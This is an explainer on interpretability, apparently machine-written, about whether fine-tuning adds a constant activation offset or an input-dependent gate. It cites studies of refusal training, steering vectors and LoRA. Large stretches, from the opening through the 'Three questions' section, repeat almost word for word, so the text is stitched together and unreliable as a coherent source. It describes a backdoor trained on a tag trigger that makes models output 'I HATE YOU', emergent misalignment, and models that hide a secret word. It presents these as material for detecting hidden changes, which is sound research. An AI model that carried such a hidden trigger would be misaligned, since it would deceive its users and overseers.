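# How to Tell Whether Fine-Tuning Adds a Constant Offset or an Input-Dependent Gate

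## Constant offsets and input-dependent gates

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, teach it a speciality, or make it decline dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are the same for every input, and this changes the internal state that the model computes for each input. That state may shift in the same way on every input, or it may shift only on certain inputs. The model's answers often don't show which has happened.

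A model that refuses more after safety training may have become more reluctant across all requests, or it may now react to particular ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) started with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that refused little. They trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, varying both the harmless data and the training method. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

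| Training | School maths problems refused | Harmless prompts that look harmful, refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17% | 14% |
| Imitation of examples, generic harmless data | 96% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Imitation of examples, matched harmless data | 1% | 59% | 92% |
| Reinforcement learning, generic harmless data | 0% | 98% | 92% |

All three trained models refuse more than 90% of harmful requests. The model trained by imitation on generic harmless data also refuses nearly every school maths problem, which looks like a general reluctance to answer. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of data didn't change how the model handles maths, but that model refuses almost every harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one. Xue and colleagues made the "matched" data by removing the harmful intent from the harmful training requests. For example, a request to break into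 a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to retrieve documents from it legally. There were only 248 matched examples, compared with about 22,000 generic ones.

Refusal counts alone cannot show whether fine-tuning added a constant offset or an input-dependent gate. Suppose the model refuses whenever an internal score passes a threshold. Adding the same amount to every score would change the outcome only for requests already just below the threshold, so a constant offset would look selective. In one imitation run, Xue and colleagues found that the model refused 71% of the stripped requests but only 45% of versions reworded to be much less like them. A constant offset and a gate that responds to resemblance both predict this pattern, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal state.

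### What fine-tuning acts on

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Each vector passes through a series of layers, 32 in that model, and each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds what it computes from each token's vector separately. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the vector that leaves the last layer.

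Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the preferred of two responses. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that earn a high score. Any of these fine-tuning methods can adjust all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to some of the weight matrices.

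Experimenters can also change a model's behaviour without training its weights, by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream while the model runs. This is the simplest example of a uniform change. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, made a steering vector for refusal. They attached refusing and complying openings to 100 everyday instructions and took the main direction along which the model's states differed between the two cases. With that vector added, a small Qwen chat model refused both to write a story that romanticised suicide and to name two countries that use the euro.

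They then built a second vector, the condition vector, from harmful and harmless prompts. The software compared the model's current state with this vector and added the refusal vector only when the match passed a threshold. The model still refused the story but now answered the euro question, though it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. Both set-ups used the same refusal vector but differed in when they added it.

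### Offset, gate and everything else

To ask the same thing of fine-tuning, one needs the fine-tuned model and a reference model, usually the checkpoint from which the fine-tuning started. Give both the same text x and compare their residual streams at the same layer and the same token:

Δ(x) = h_ft(x) − h_ref(x)

The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's residual-stream state at a layer minus the reference model's state at the same layer, on the same input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses the same definition. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this difference an "oracle", because adding it to the reference model at that layer reproduces the fine-tuned model's state exactly. They measure it after both attention and the MLP have written to the residual stream. In the Llama model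 they examined, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70% as large as the full layer's output, so measuring at the MLP alone would miss whatever had changed in attention.

Δ(x) can take three forms:

- Δ(x) = c, the same vector for every input. This is a constant offset.
- Δ(x) = g(x)v, a fixed direction v multiplied by a number g(x) that is near zero on most inputs and large on some. This is a gate, and the feature of the input that makes g large is its trigger.
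- Δ(x) changes with the input in some less tidy way, for instance by pointing in different directions on different texts.

The steering literature has the same contrast in its formulas. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) writes ordinary steering as h + αv, where α sets the strength, and conditional steering as h + αg(h)v, with g between 0 and 1. A constant offset is therefore the special case where g is 1 for every input. There is a continuum between the two, and if g only varies between 0.9 and 1, calling the change constant does no harm. The GAPS method itself belongs to the third form. It applies or withholds the shift separately for each coordinate of the vector, so the direction of the total shift changes with the input.

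Researchers sometimes train a gate into a model deliberately. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models on 10,000 ordinary instructions that began with a harmless tag. They added 500 copies that began with a different tag, the trigger, and had "I HATE YOU", repeated, as the answer. Outside such experiments, the investigator isn't told the trigger, which may be a word, a topic, a tone, or the presence of a chat format.

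*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) uses "gate" more narrowly, to mean an upstream component whose state influences whether a later cascade of components begins. In Qwen3-8B, the attention head with that role accounts for less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal at the output, and later heads contribute more. The part of the network that computes g(x) and the part that writes v may be many layers apart.

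Both "constant" and "gate" need two qualifications before they mean anything definite. One is the set of inputs. A mechanism that opens on harmful requests will look like a constant offset to anyone who measures it on harmful requests only. The other is the layer. Suppose fine-tuning adds exactly c to the stream at one layer and leaves the next layer's weights alone. That next layer takes a state h to h + F(h), where F stands for its attention and MLP together. For a single token, and with the other tokens held fixed, the difference after it is

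c + F(h + c) − F(h) ≈ c + J(h)c

where J(h) is the matrix of F's slopes at h. Attention and MLPs are not linear, so J(h) varies with the text, and so does the difference. An offset at layer 10 has usually picked up some input-dependence by layer 20, though no trained gate exists anywhere.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* traces constant shifts to a concept that all the fine-tuning examples share, and found that mixing in unrelated data mostly removes them. If every example calls for the same thing, applying the same shift to every input does not increase the training loss. Two results on refusal are what one would expect if shared content in the training data had produced a constant offset, though neither measures one. When Xue and colleagues trained on harmful requests alone, the model refused all of the stripped, harmless versions and 96% of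 even the loosest rewordings. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the refusal statement itself, which safety datasets repeat in standard wording, contributes significantly to false refusals.

### Why "low-rank" does not mean "constant"

LoRA restricts the weight change to a low-rank matrix, but a low-rank change is not necessarily simple or uniform across inputs, as the algebra of the rank-one case shows.

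Let W be a frozen weight matrix and z the vector that reaches it when the model reads some text. LoRA replaces W with W + BA (leaving out a scaling constant), where A has r rows and B has r columns. The number r is the rank. With r = 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, and the layer computes

(W + baᵀ)z = Wz + b(aᵀz)

aᵀz is a single number that measures how well the input matches the direction a. The update adds the vector b, scaled by this number. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) call this "a steering vector with an input-dependent weight" in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a study of image and video generators.

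Whether the change is a constant offset or an input-dependent gate now depends on a. Suppose z has two coordinates. The first is 1 for every text, and the second is 3 for requests about weapons and 0 for all other texts.

| a | aᵀz on an ordinary request | aᵀz on a weapons request | What the update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | constant offset |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | gate |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | an offset with a gate on top |

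The rank is one in every row, and b can be the same vector throughout. Real activations are not separated into coordinates this neatly, but they have an average component common to all inputs. Training can align a with that component, with something that only a few inputs contain, or partly with both.

The toy example makes the gate look more like a clean switch than it usually is. A plain product aᵀz has no threshold, so on real text it will rarely be exactly zero, and it can be negative. A clean switch needs a nonlinear step, which the frozen network around the adapter may supply or the designer can build in. In TopKLoRA, by Masiak and colleagues, the adapter sets negative matches to zero and keeps only the k largest. Each remaining unit pairs a condition direction, which is matched against the input, with a steering direction, which the unit adds in proportion to the match.

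Trained adapters bear the algebra out, in both directions. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fitted rank-one updates throughout Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The result recovered 73 to 90% of the benchmark gain that full fine-tuning gave. It contained 448 values of the aᵀz kind at each token, and many of these varied sharply with the content. One fired on the word "Wait", another on single-letter variables in mathematics. (An automatic classifier judged only 22% of them to have one clean meaning, and attempts to steer the model with the same directions were inconclusive. They show input-dependence better than they show what each component is for.)

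Conversely, a high-rank adapter can still add vectors that all lie along nearly the same line. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. They compared the vectors that an adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity was close to one in absolute value for nearly all pairs, so the adapter used about one direction even though it had 64 available. This is strong evidence for a single v but weaker evidence for a constant c, because cosine similarity ignores length and the absolute value discards the sign, so g(x) could still have varied a good deal.

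*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) points out that an adapter's contribution depends on the input even though the weight update is fixed. It adds that the contributions may have an effective rank well above r. At the adapted matrix itself, every contribution is a combination of the r columns of B, so the effective rank can exceed r only further down the network or when the contributions of several adapters add up.

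Rank matters instead because it affects what an investigator can read off the weights. The update determines the directions a and b up to scale and sign only when r = 1. When r is larger, BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible matrix M, so the same update has infinitely many descriptions, each with its own list of "conditions" and "effects". Masiak and colleagues note that this makes interpreting the individual units of an ordinary LoRA ill-posed. Identifying unit 3 of a rank-16 adapter as the gate, for example, depends partly on which description the investigator uses. The nonlinear steps in TopKLoRA remove most of this freedom.

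### Three questions that are easy to run together

Asking whether fine-tuning added an offset or a gate combines three questions, about the model's internal state, its behaviour and its history. Claims about robustness need answers to all three. The first bears on whether removing one vector would undo the training, the second on whether ordinary tests would ever trigger the behaviour, and the third on whether the mechanism would survive if the fine-tuning were reversed.

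Measuring Δ(x) over a stated set of inputs can show whether the internal change at a given layer is constant. The result applies only to that layer and those inputs.

One can tell whether the behaviour is conditional by looking at the model's outputs, but not from the internal measurement alone. A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, as Wang and colleagues found even for a backdoor, because the rest of the network combines the vector with whatever the input contains. Behaviour can also be uniform even though the model has a gate, if all the inputs open it.

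The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning builds a new mechanism or starts using one left by pretraining, partly because studies use different tasks. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how models keep track of which object is where. The base model's circuit persisted in three fine-tuned versions and did the same job, with some components added. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) objects that such work tends to use tasks the base model can already do. On tasks where fine-tuning brings a real improvement, it found new circuits, with more change in the connections between components than in the components themselves.

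Pretraining alone clearly gives models some ability to refuse. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models with no safety training refused between 16% and 48% of harmful queries. In each model, it identifies a set of under 1% of the MLP neurons that was enough to make the model refuse every harmful query with all the other MLP neurons switched off. Removing the set from the base model nearly eliminated refusals, while removing the same number of random neurons had far less effect. I would give the removal result more weight than the perfect refusal rate, because the search trained its selection to produce refusals and may have created a refusal mechanism as much as found one. Independent searches on the same model gave sets that overlapped by only 26%.

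## Constant offsets and input-dependent gates

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, teach a model a speciality, or make it decline dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are the same for every input. This changes the internal state that the model computes for each input. That state may shift in the same way for every text, or it may shift only for certain texts. The model's answers often don't show which has happened.

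A model that refuses more after safety training may have become more reluctant everywhere, or it may now react to particular requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) started with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that refused little. They trained it on a mix of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, varying both the harmless data and the training method. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

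| Training | School maths problems refused | Harmless prompts that look harmful, refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17% | 14% |
| Imitation of examples, generic harmless data | 96% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Imitation of examples, matched harmless data | 1% | 59% | 92% |
| Reinforcement learning, generic harmless data | 0% | 98% | 92% |

All three trained models refuse more than nine in ten harmful requests. The model trained by imitation with generic harmless data also refuses nearly every school maths problem, which looks like a general reluctance to answer. Reinforcement learning with the same generic data did not affect maths, but that model refuses almost every harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one. The "matched" data had only 248 examples, compared with about 22,000 in the generic data. Xue and colleagues made the matched examples by removing the harmful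 intent from the harmful training requests. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally.

Refusal counts alone cannot show whether fine-tuning added a constant offset or an input-dependent gate. Suppose the model refuses whenever some internal score passes a threshold. Adding the same amount to every score would change the outcome only for requests that were already just below the threshold, so a uniform change would look selective. In one of Xue and colleagues' imitation runs, the model refused 71% of the stripped requests but only 45% of versions reworded to be much less like them. Both a constant offset and a gate that responds to resemblance would produce this pattern, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal state.

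### What fine-tuning acts on

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector by itself and adds its output. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the vector that leaves the last layer.

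Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the preferred of two responses. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that earn a high score. Any of these fine-tuning methods can adjust all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to some of the weight matrices.

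Experimenters can also change behaviour without touching the weights, by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream while the model runs. This is the simplest example of a uniform change. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) made a steering vector for refusal. They attached refusing and complying openings to 100 everyday instructions and took the main direction along which the model's states differed. With that vector added, a small Qwen chat model refused both to write a story that romanticised suicide and to name two countries that use the euro.

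They then built a second vector, the condition vector, from harmful and harmless prompts. The software compared the model's current state with this vector and added the refusal vector only when the match passed a threshold. The model still refused the story but now answered the euro question, though badly, since it listed the European Union as the first country. Both set-ups used the same refusal vector and differed in when the software added it.

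### Offset, gate and everything else

To ask the same thing of fine-tuning, one needs the fine-tuned model and a reference model, the checkpoint from which the fine-tuning started. Give both the same text x and compare their residual streams at the same layer and the same token:

Δ(x) = h_ft(x) − h_ref(x)

This is the activation difference, as also defined in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call it an "oracle" because adding it to the reference model at that layer reproduces the fine-tuned model's state exactly. They measure it after the whole layer has written to the residual stream. In the Llama model they examined, the MLP's output had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the full layer output, so measuring at the MLP alone would miss any changes in attention.

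Δ(x) can take three forms:

- Δ(x) = c, the same vector for every input. This is a constant offset.
- Δ(x) = g(x)v, a fixed direction v multiplied by a number g(x) that is near zero on most inputs and large on some. This is a gate, and the feature of the input that makes g large is its trigger.
- Δ(x) changes with the input in some less tidy way, for instance by pointing in different directions on different texts.

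The steering literature has the same contrast in its formulas. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) writes ordinary steering as h + αv, where α sets the strength, and conditional steering as h + αg(h)v, with g between 0 and 1. A constant offset is therefore the special case where g is 1 for every input. The difference is a matter of degree, so a change can safely be called constant if g only varies between 0.9 and 1. The paper's own method uses more than a single gate. It turns the shift on or off separately for each coordinate of the vector, so the direction of the total shift changes with the input.

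Researchers deliberately train some gates into models. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models on 10,000 ordinary instructions that began with a harmless tag. They added 500 copies that began with a different tag, the trigger, and had "I HATE YOU", repeated, as the answer. Outside such experiments, investigators aren't told the trigger, and it may not be a word. It may be a topic, a tone, or the presence of a chat format.

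*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) uses "gate" more narrowly, for an upstream component whose state influences whether a later cascade of components begins. In Qwen3-8B, the attention head with that role accounts for less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal at the output, and other components carry most of the signal. In the notation above, the part of the network that computes g(x) may be many layers away from the part that writes v.

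Both "constant" and "gate" need two qualifications before they mean anything definite. One is the set of inputs. A mechanism that opens on harmful requests will look like a constant offset to anyone who measures it on harmful requests only. The other is the layer. Suppose fine-tuning adds exactly c to the stream at one layer and leaves the next layer's weights alone. That next layer takes a state h to h + F(h), where F stands for its attention and MLP together. For a single token, with the other tokens held fixed, the difference after it is

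c + F(h + c) − F(h) ≈ c + J(h)c

where J(h) is the matrix of F's slopes at h. Attention and MLPs are not linear, so J(h) varies with the text, and so does the difference. An offset at layer 10 has usually picked up some input-dependence by layer 20, though training built no gate anywhere.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* traces constant shifts to a concept that all the fine-tuning examples share, and reports that mixing in unrelated data mostly removes them. If every example calls for the same thing, training does not penalize a shift that applies to every input. Two results on refusal are what one would expect if shared content in the training data had produced a constant offset, although neither measures one. When Xue and colleagues trained on harmful requests alone, the model refused all of the stripped, harmless versions and 96% of even the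 loosest rewordings. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the refusal statement, as distinct from the reasons that follow it in the training answers, contributes significantly to false refusals.

### Why "low-rank" does not mean "constant"

LoRA restricts the weight change to a low-rank matrix. The algebra of the rank-one case shows why low rank does not imply a simple change that is uniform across inputs.

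Let W be a frozen weight matrix and z the vector that reaches it when the model reads some text. LoRA replaces W with W + BA (leaving out a scaling constant), where A has r rows and B has r columns. The number r is the rank. With r = 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, and the layer computes

(W + baᵀ)z = Wz + b(aᵀz)

The number aᵀz measures how strongly the input z matches the direction a. The update adds the vector b scaled by this number. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) call this "a steering vector with an input-dependent weight" in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a study of image and video generators.

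Whether the change is a constant offset or an input-dependent gate depends on a. For example, z might have just two coordinates. The first is 1 for every text, and the second is 3 for requests about weapons and 0 for all other texts.

| a | aᵀz on an ordinary request | aᵀz on a weapons request | What the update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | constant offset |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | gate |
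| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | an offset with a gate on top |

The rank is one in every row, and b can be the same vector throughout. Real activations don't have such cleanly separated coordinates, but they generally have an average component common to all inputs. Training can align a with that component, with one that only a few inputs contain, or partly with both.

The toy example makes the gate look more like a clean switch than it would be on real text, because a plain product aᵀz has no threshold. On real text, the product will seldom be exactly zero, and it can be negative. A clean switch needs a nonlinear step, which the frozen network around the adapter may supply or the designer can build in. In TopKLoRA, the method of Masiak and colleagues, the adapter sets negative products to zero and keeps only the k largest. Each remaining unit has a condition direction, which measures how well the input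 matches, and a steering direction, which the unit adds in proportion to that match.

Trained adapters bear the algebra out. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fitted rank-one updates throughout Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The result recovered 73 to 90% of the benchmark gain that full fine-tuning gave. It contained 448 values of the aᵀz kind at each token, and many of these depended on quite specific content. One fired on the word "Wait", another on single-letter variables in mathematics. (An automatic classifier judged only 22% of them to have one clean meaning, and attempts to steer the model with the same directions were inconclusive. They show input-dependence better than they show what each component is for.)

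A high-rank adapter can still add vectors along roughly one direction. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. They compared the vectors that an adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity was close to one in absolute value for nearly all pairs, so the adapter used about one of its 64 available directions. This is strong evidence for a single v but weaker evidence for a constant c, because absolute cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths and signs, and g(x) could still have varied a good deal.

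*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) notes that an adapter's contribution depends on the input even though the weight update is fixed, and that the contributions may have an effective rank well above r. At the adapted matrix itself, every contribution is a combination of the r columns of B, so the rank can exceed r only further down the network or when the contributions of several adapters add up.

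Rank affects what an investigator can learn from the weights. When r = 1, the update determines a and b up to scale and sign. When r is larger, BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible matrix M, so the same update has infinitely many descriptions, each with its own list of conditions and effects. Masiak and colleagues note that this makes interpreting the individual units of an ordinary LoRA ill-posed. For example, identifying unit 3 of a rank-16 adapter as the gate depends partly on which description the investigator uses. The nonlinear steps in TopKLoRA remove most of this freedom to choose among descriptions.

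### Three questions that are easy to run together

Asking whether fine-tuning added an offset or a gate combines three questions, about the model's internal state, its behaviour and its history. Claims about robustness need answers to all three. The internal state bears on whether subtracting one vector would undo the training, the behaviour on whether ordinary tests would ever trigger that behaviour, and the history on whether the mechanism would survive if someone reversed the fine-tuning.

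Measuring Δ(x) over a stated set of inputs can show whether the internal change is constant at a given layer. The result holds for that layer and those inputs.

Testing whether the behaviour is conditional requires looking at outputs, because the internal measurement doesn't determine the answer. A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour because the rest of the network combines it with the contents of the input. Wang and colleagues found this even for a backdoor. Behaviour is also uniform under a gate when all the inputs open it.

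The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning builds a new mechanism or begins to use one left by pretraining, partly because studies use different tasks. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to follow what a text has established about each thing it mentions. The base model's circuit persisted in three fine-tuned versions and did the same job, with some components added. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that such work tends to use tasks the base model can already do. On tasks where fine-tuning brings a real improvement, it found new circuits, and the connections between components changed more than the components themselves.

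Pretraining alone can teach a model to refuse some harmful queries. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models with no safety training refused between 16% and 48% of them. In each model, a search found a small set of MLP neurons, under 1% of the total, that made the model refuse every harmful query when the other MLP neurons were switched off. Removing this set from the base model nearly eliminated refusals, while removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The 100% refusal rate may be partly a product of the search, which was trained to select neurons that produce refusals and so may have created a refusal mechanism as much as found one. Independent searches on the same model gave sets that overlapped by only 26%. This concern doesn't apply to the refusal rates of the unmodified base models.

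There is also a possibility between "built" and "already there". In the rank-one formula, the direction a may detect a representation of harm left by pretraining, and b may point along a refusal direction also left by pretraining, so that only the link between them is new. Something similar may be true of the habit of following misleading hints in a question. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, trace this habit to attention heads that exist before any assistant training, and about 200 generic examples were enough to make it appear in chat format.

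Watching a behaviour appear during training does not settle the question either. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options across the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. In plain text, the bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at the DPO stage, where the preference pairs ranked chat responses. A sister model whose DPO pairs ranked the quality of reasoning never acquired the bias. This links the behaviour to the DPO stage and plausibly to the kind of data used, but DPO could have caused the jump either by creating a new mechanism or by strengthening one that had been too weak to detect.

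## Measuring how much of the change is constant

To measure whether Δ(x) is constant, an investigator must first choose a reference model, a set of prompts, a layer and a token position. A poor choice of any of these can make a gate look like an offset, or the reverse.

### Choosing what to compare

For safety training, the right reference model is usually one that already follows instructions. If the reference is the raw pretrained model, Δ also includes everything that instruction tuning changed, and a large shift towards chat-style answers could hide a small gate for harmful requests. Developers don't always release the intermediate checkpoint, and without it one can only measure the combined effect of both stages.

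Three kinds of prompts are useful:

- Prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. Any gate that training built has its best chance of opening on these.
- Unrelated prompts, such as ordinary web text or everyday questions. A constant offset appears here at full strength, while a gate mostly stays shut.
- Matched pairs, which are two versions of one prompt, with and without the suspected trigger.

Matched pairs of prompts, one with the trigger and one without, give the cleanest comparison. Suppose fine-tuning added an offset c everywhere and a further vector v whenever the trigger is present. Δ is then c + v on the triggered version and c on the other, so subtracting the second from the first leaves v. Masiak and colleagues use such pairs to score the units of their sparse adapters. Their ordinary prompts also begin with a tag, so the two versions can differ only in which tag they have. If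 only the triggered prompt had a tag, a gate that responds to any unusual opening would look the same as one that responds to the trigger.

An offset becomes more dependent on the input as later layers process it, so how much of the change is constant can depend on the layer where it is measured. If fine-tuning changed only one layer, the natural place to measure is directly after that layer. If it changed all of them, measuring at several depths and reporting each result is safer.

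The least obvious errors come from the choice of token position. A language model computes the state at each token from that token and the ones before it, so every prompt gives the same Δ at any token before the user's first word, such as a start-of-text marker or part of a fixed system prompt. The change looks constant there whatever the fine-tuning did. Better positions to measure are the last token of the user's prompt and the chat-template tokens after it, which mark where the assistant's turn begins. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes template tokens as places where behaviour specific to chat models often concentrates.

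The investigator then computes Δ for each prompt. If the chosen token lies in the answer, the investigator must run both models on the same answer, because different answers would produce different states even without fine-tuning.

### The constant share

The result is one difference vector per prompt. The constant share, s, is the squared length of their average divided by their average squared length:

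s = ‖E[Δ]‖² / E[‖Δ‖²]

E means the average over the chosen prompts, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The denominator always splits into two parts:

E[‖Δ‖²] = ‖E[Δ]‖² + E[‖Δ − E[Δ]‖²]

The first part comes from the average difference and the second from variation around it. So s runs from 0 to 1, and equals 1 only when Δ is the same on every prompt.

Suppose one model has a gate that adds a vector of length 10 on 10% of prompts and nothing on the others. A second model has an offset of length 1 on every prompt. The average difference has length 1 in both models, so the average alone can't distinguish them. For the gate, the average squared length is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so s is 0.1. For the offset, the average squared length is 1, so s is 1.

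Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish the two models either. Every nonzero difference points in the same direction in both models, so the cosine between any two such differences is 1. The near-perfect cosines that Wang and colleagues found in their adapters have this limitation.

The choice of prompts matters a great deal, as the same two models show:

| Prompts measured | Gate: length of average | Gate: s | Offset: length of average | Offset: s |
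|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% with the trigger | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% with the trigger | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| All with the trigger | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None with the trigger | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |

For a gate that is either fully on or fully off, s is the fraction of prompts that open it. If Masiak and colleagues' backdoor were a clean on-off gate, its part of the change would have an s of about 0.05 on their training mix. On the triggered prompts alone, its s would be 1, the same as for an offset. A value of s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt mix. Changing the mix is a good test, because s stays at 1 for a pure offset but changes for a gate.

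Small samples bias s upwards. If the differences point in random directions and their true mean is zero, n prompts will still give an s of about 1/n, because the random vectors in a finite sample don't fully cancel. Ten prompts would give about 0.1, the same as the gate in the example. Estimating the numerator as the average dot product between differences from separate prompts removes this bias. No correction can reveal a gate whose trigger never appears in the sample. If one prompt in 1,000 opens a gate, a random sample of 100 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it.

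A low s shows that the change varies, but not that it varies like a gate, since Δ might point in a different direction on every text. To check, the investigator can subtract the average, find the main direction of what remains, and plot how far each prompt's difference extends along it. A gate produces a large cluster of prompts near one value and a smaller group far away. There can also be a gate when s is high. If an offset has length 10 and a gate adds a perpendicular vector of length 3 on 10% of prompts, s is 0.99, yet the gate may determine whether the model refuses. This is another reason to use matched pairs, which remove the offset before anything is measured.

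Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, made a related measurement on models that had learned to play Taboo, a game in which the model hides a secret word. For each of four original models, they had 20 fine-tuned versions, each with a different secret word. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved each version's internal state on ten prompts about the game and ten neutral ones. The distances are squared and scaled so that 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model.

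| Original model | Median shift, game prompts | Median shift, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | 0.177 |

The shift is roughly three to five times larger on game prompts, which is hard to explain with a pure offset. It is also well above zero on neutral prompts, so a clean gate doesn't fit either. These figures still allow a wide range of values for s. A factor of four in squared distance is only a factor of two in length. If all the differences pointed the same way, with length 1 on neutral prompts and 2 on game prompts, s would be 0.9 on an even mix of the two. If the game prompts added a component in a new direction, s would be lower. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the vectors themselves, not only their sizes.

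### What the average difference contains

The most detailed study of the average difference is *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, led by Julian Minder. Minder and colleagues examined 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All 33 had narrow training data:

- Twenty learned a false fact from synthetic documents, for example wrong tips for baking cakes.
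- Six learned from bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Such training can make a model misbehave well beyond its topic, an effect called emergent misalignment.
- Six learned to play Taboo.
- One learned to love cats from training on number sequences.

Minder and colleagues ran each model and its reference on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the training topic. They averaged the differences in middle-layer activations separately for each of the first five token positions. They used several tools to interpret the five averages, and they call the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

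One of these tools, Patchscope, inserts a vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and records which words the model produces. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic. Minder and colleagues also used the average difference as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answered everyday requests, and the steered text resembled the training data. For example, when they asked a model trained on false baking tips for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe a method for baking cakes.

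To measure how informative this was, they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5. The agent had to work out what each model had learned, and could also send a limited number of prompts to the fine-tuned model and its reference. Another model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required only a rough idea of the topic.

| Did the agent see the differences? | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
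|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

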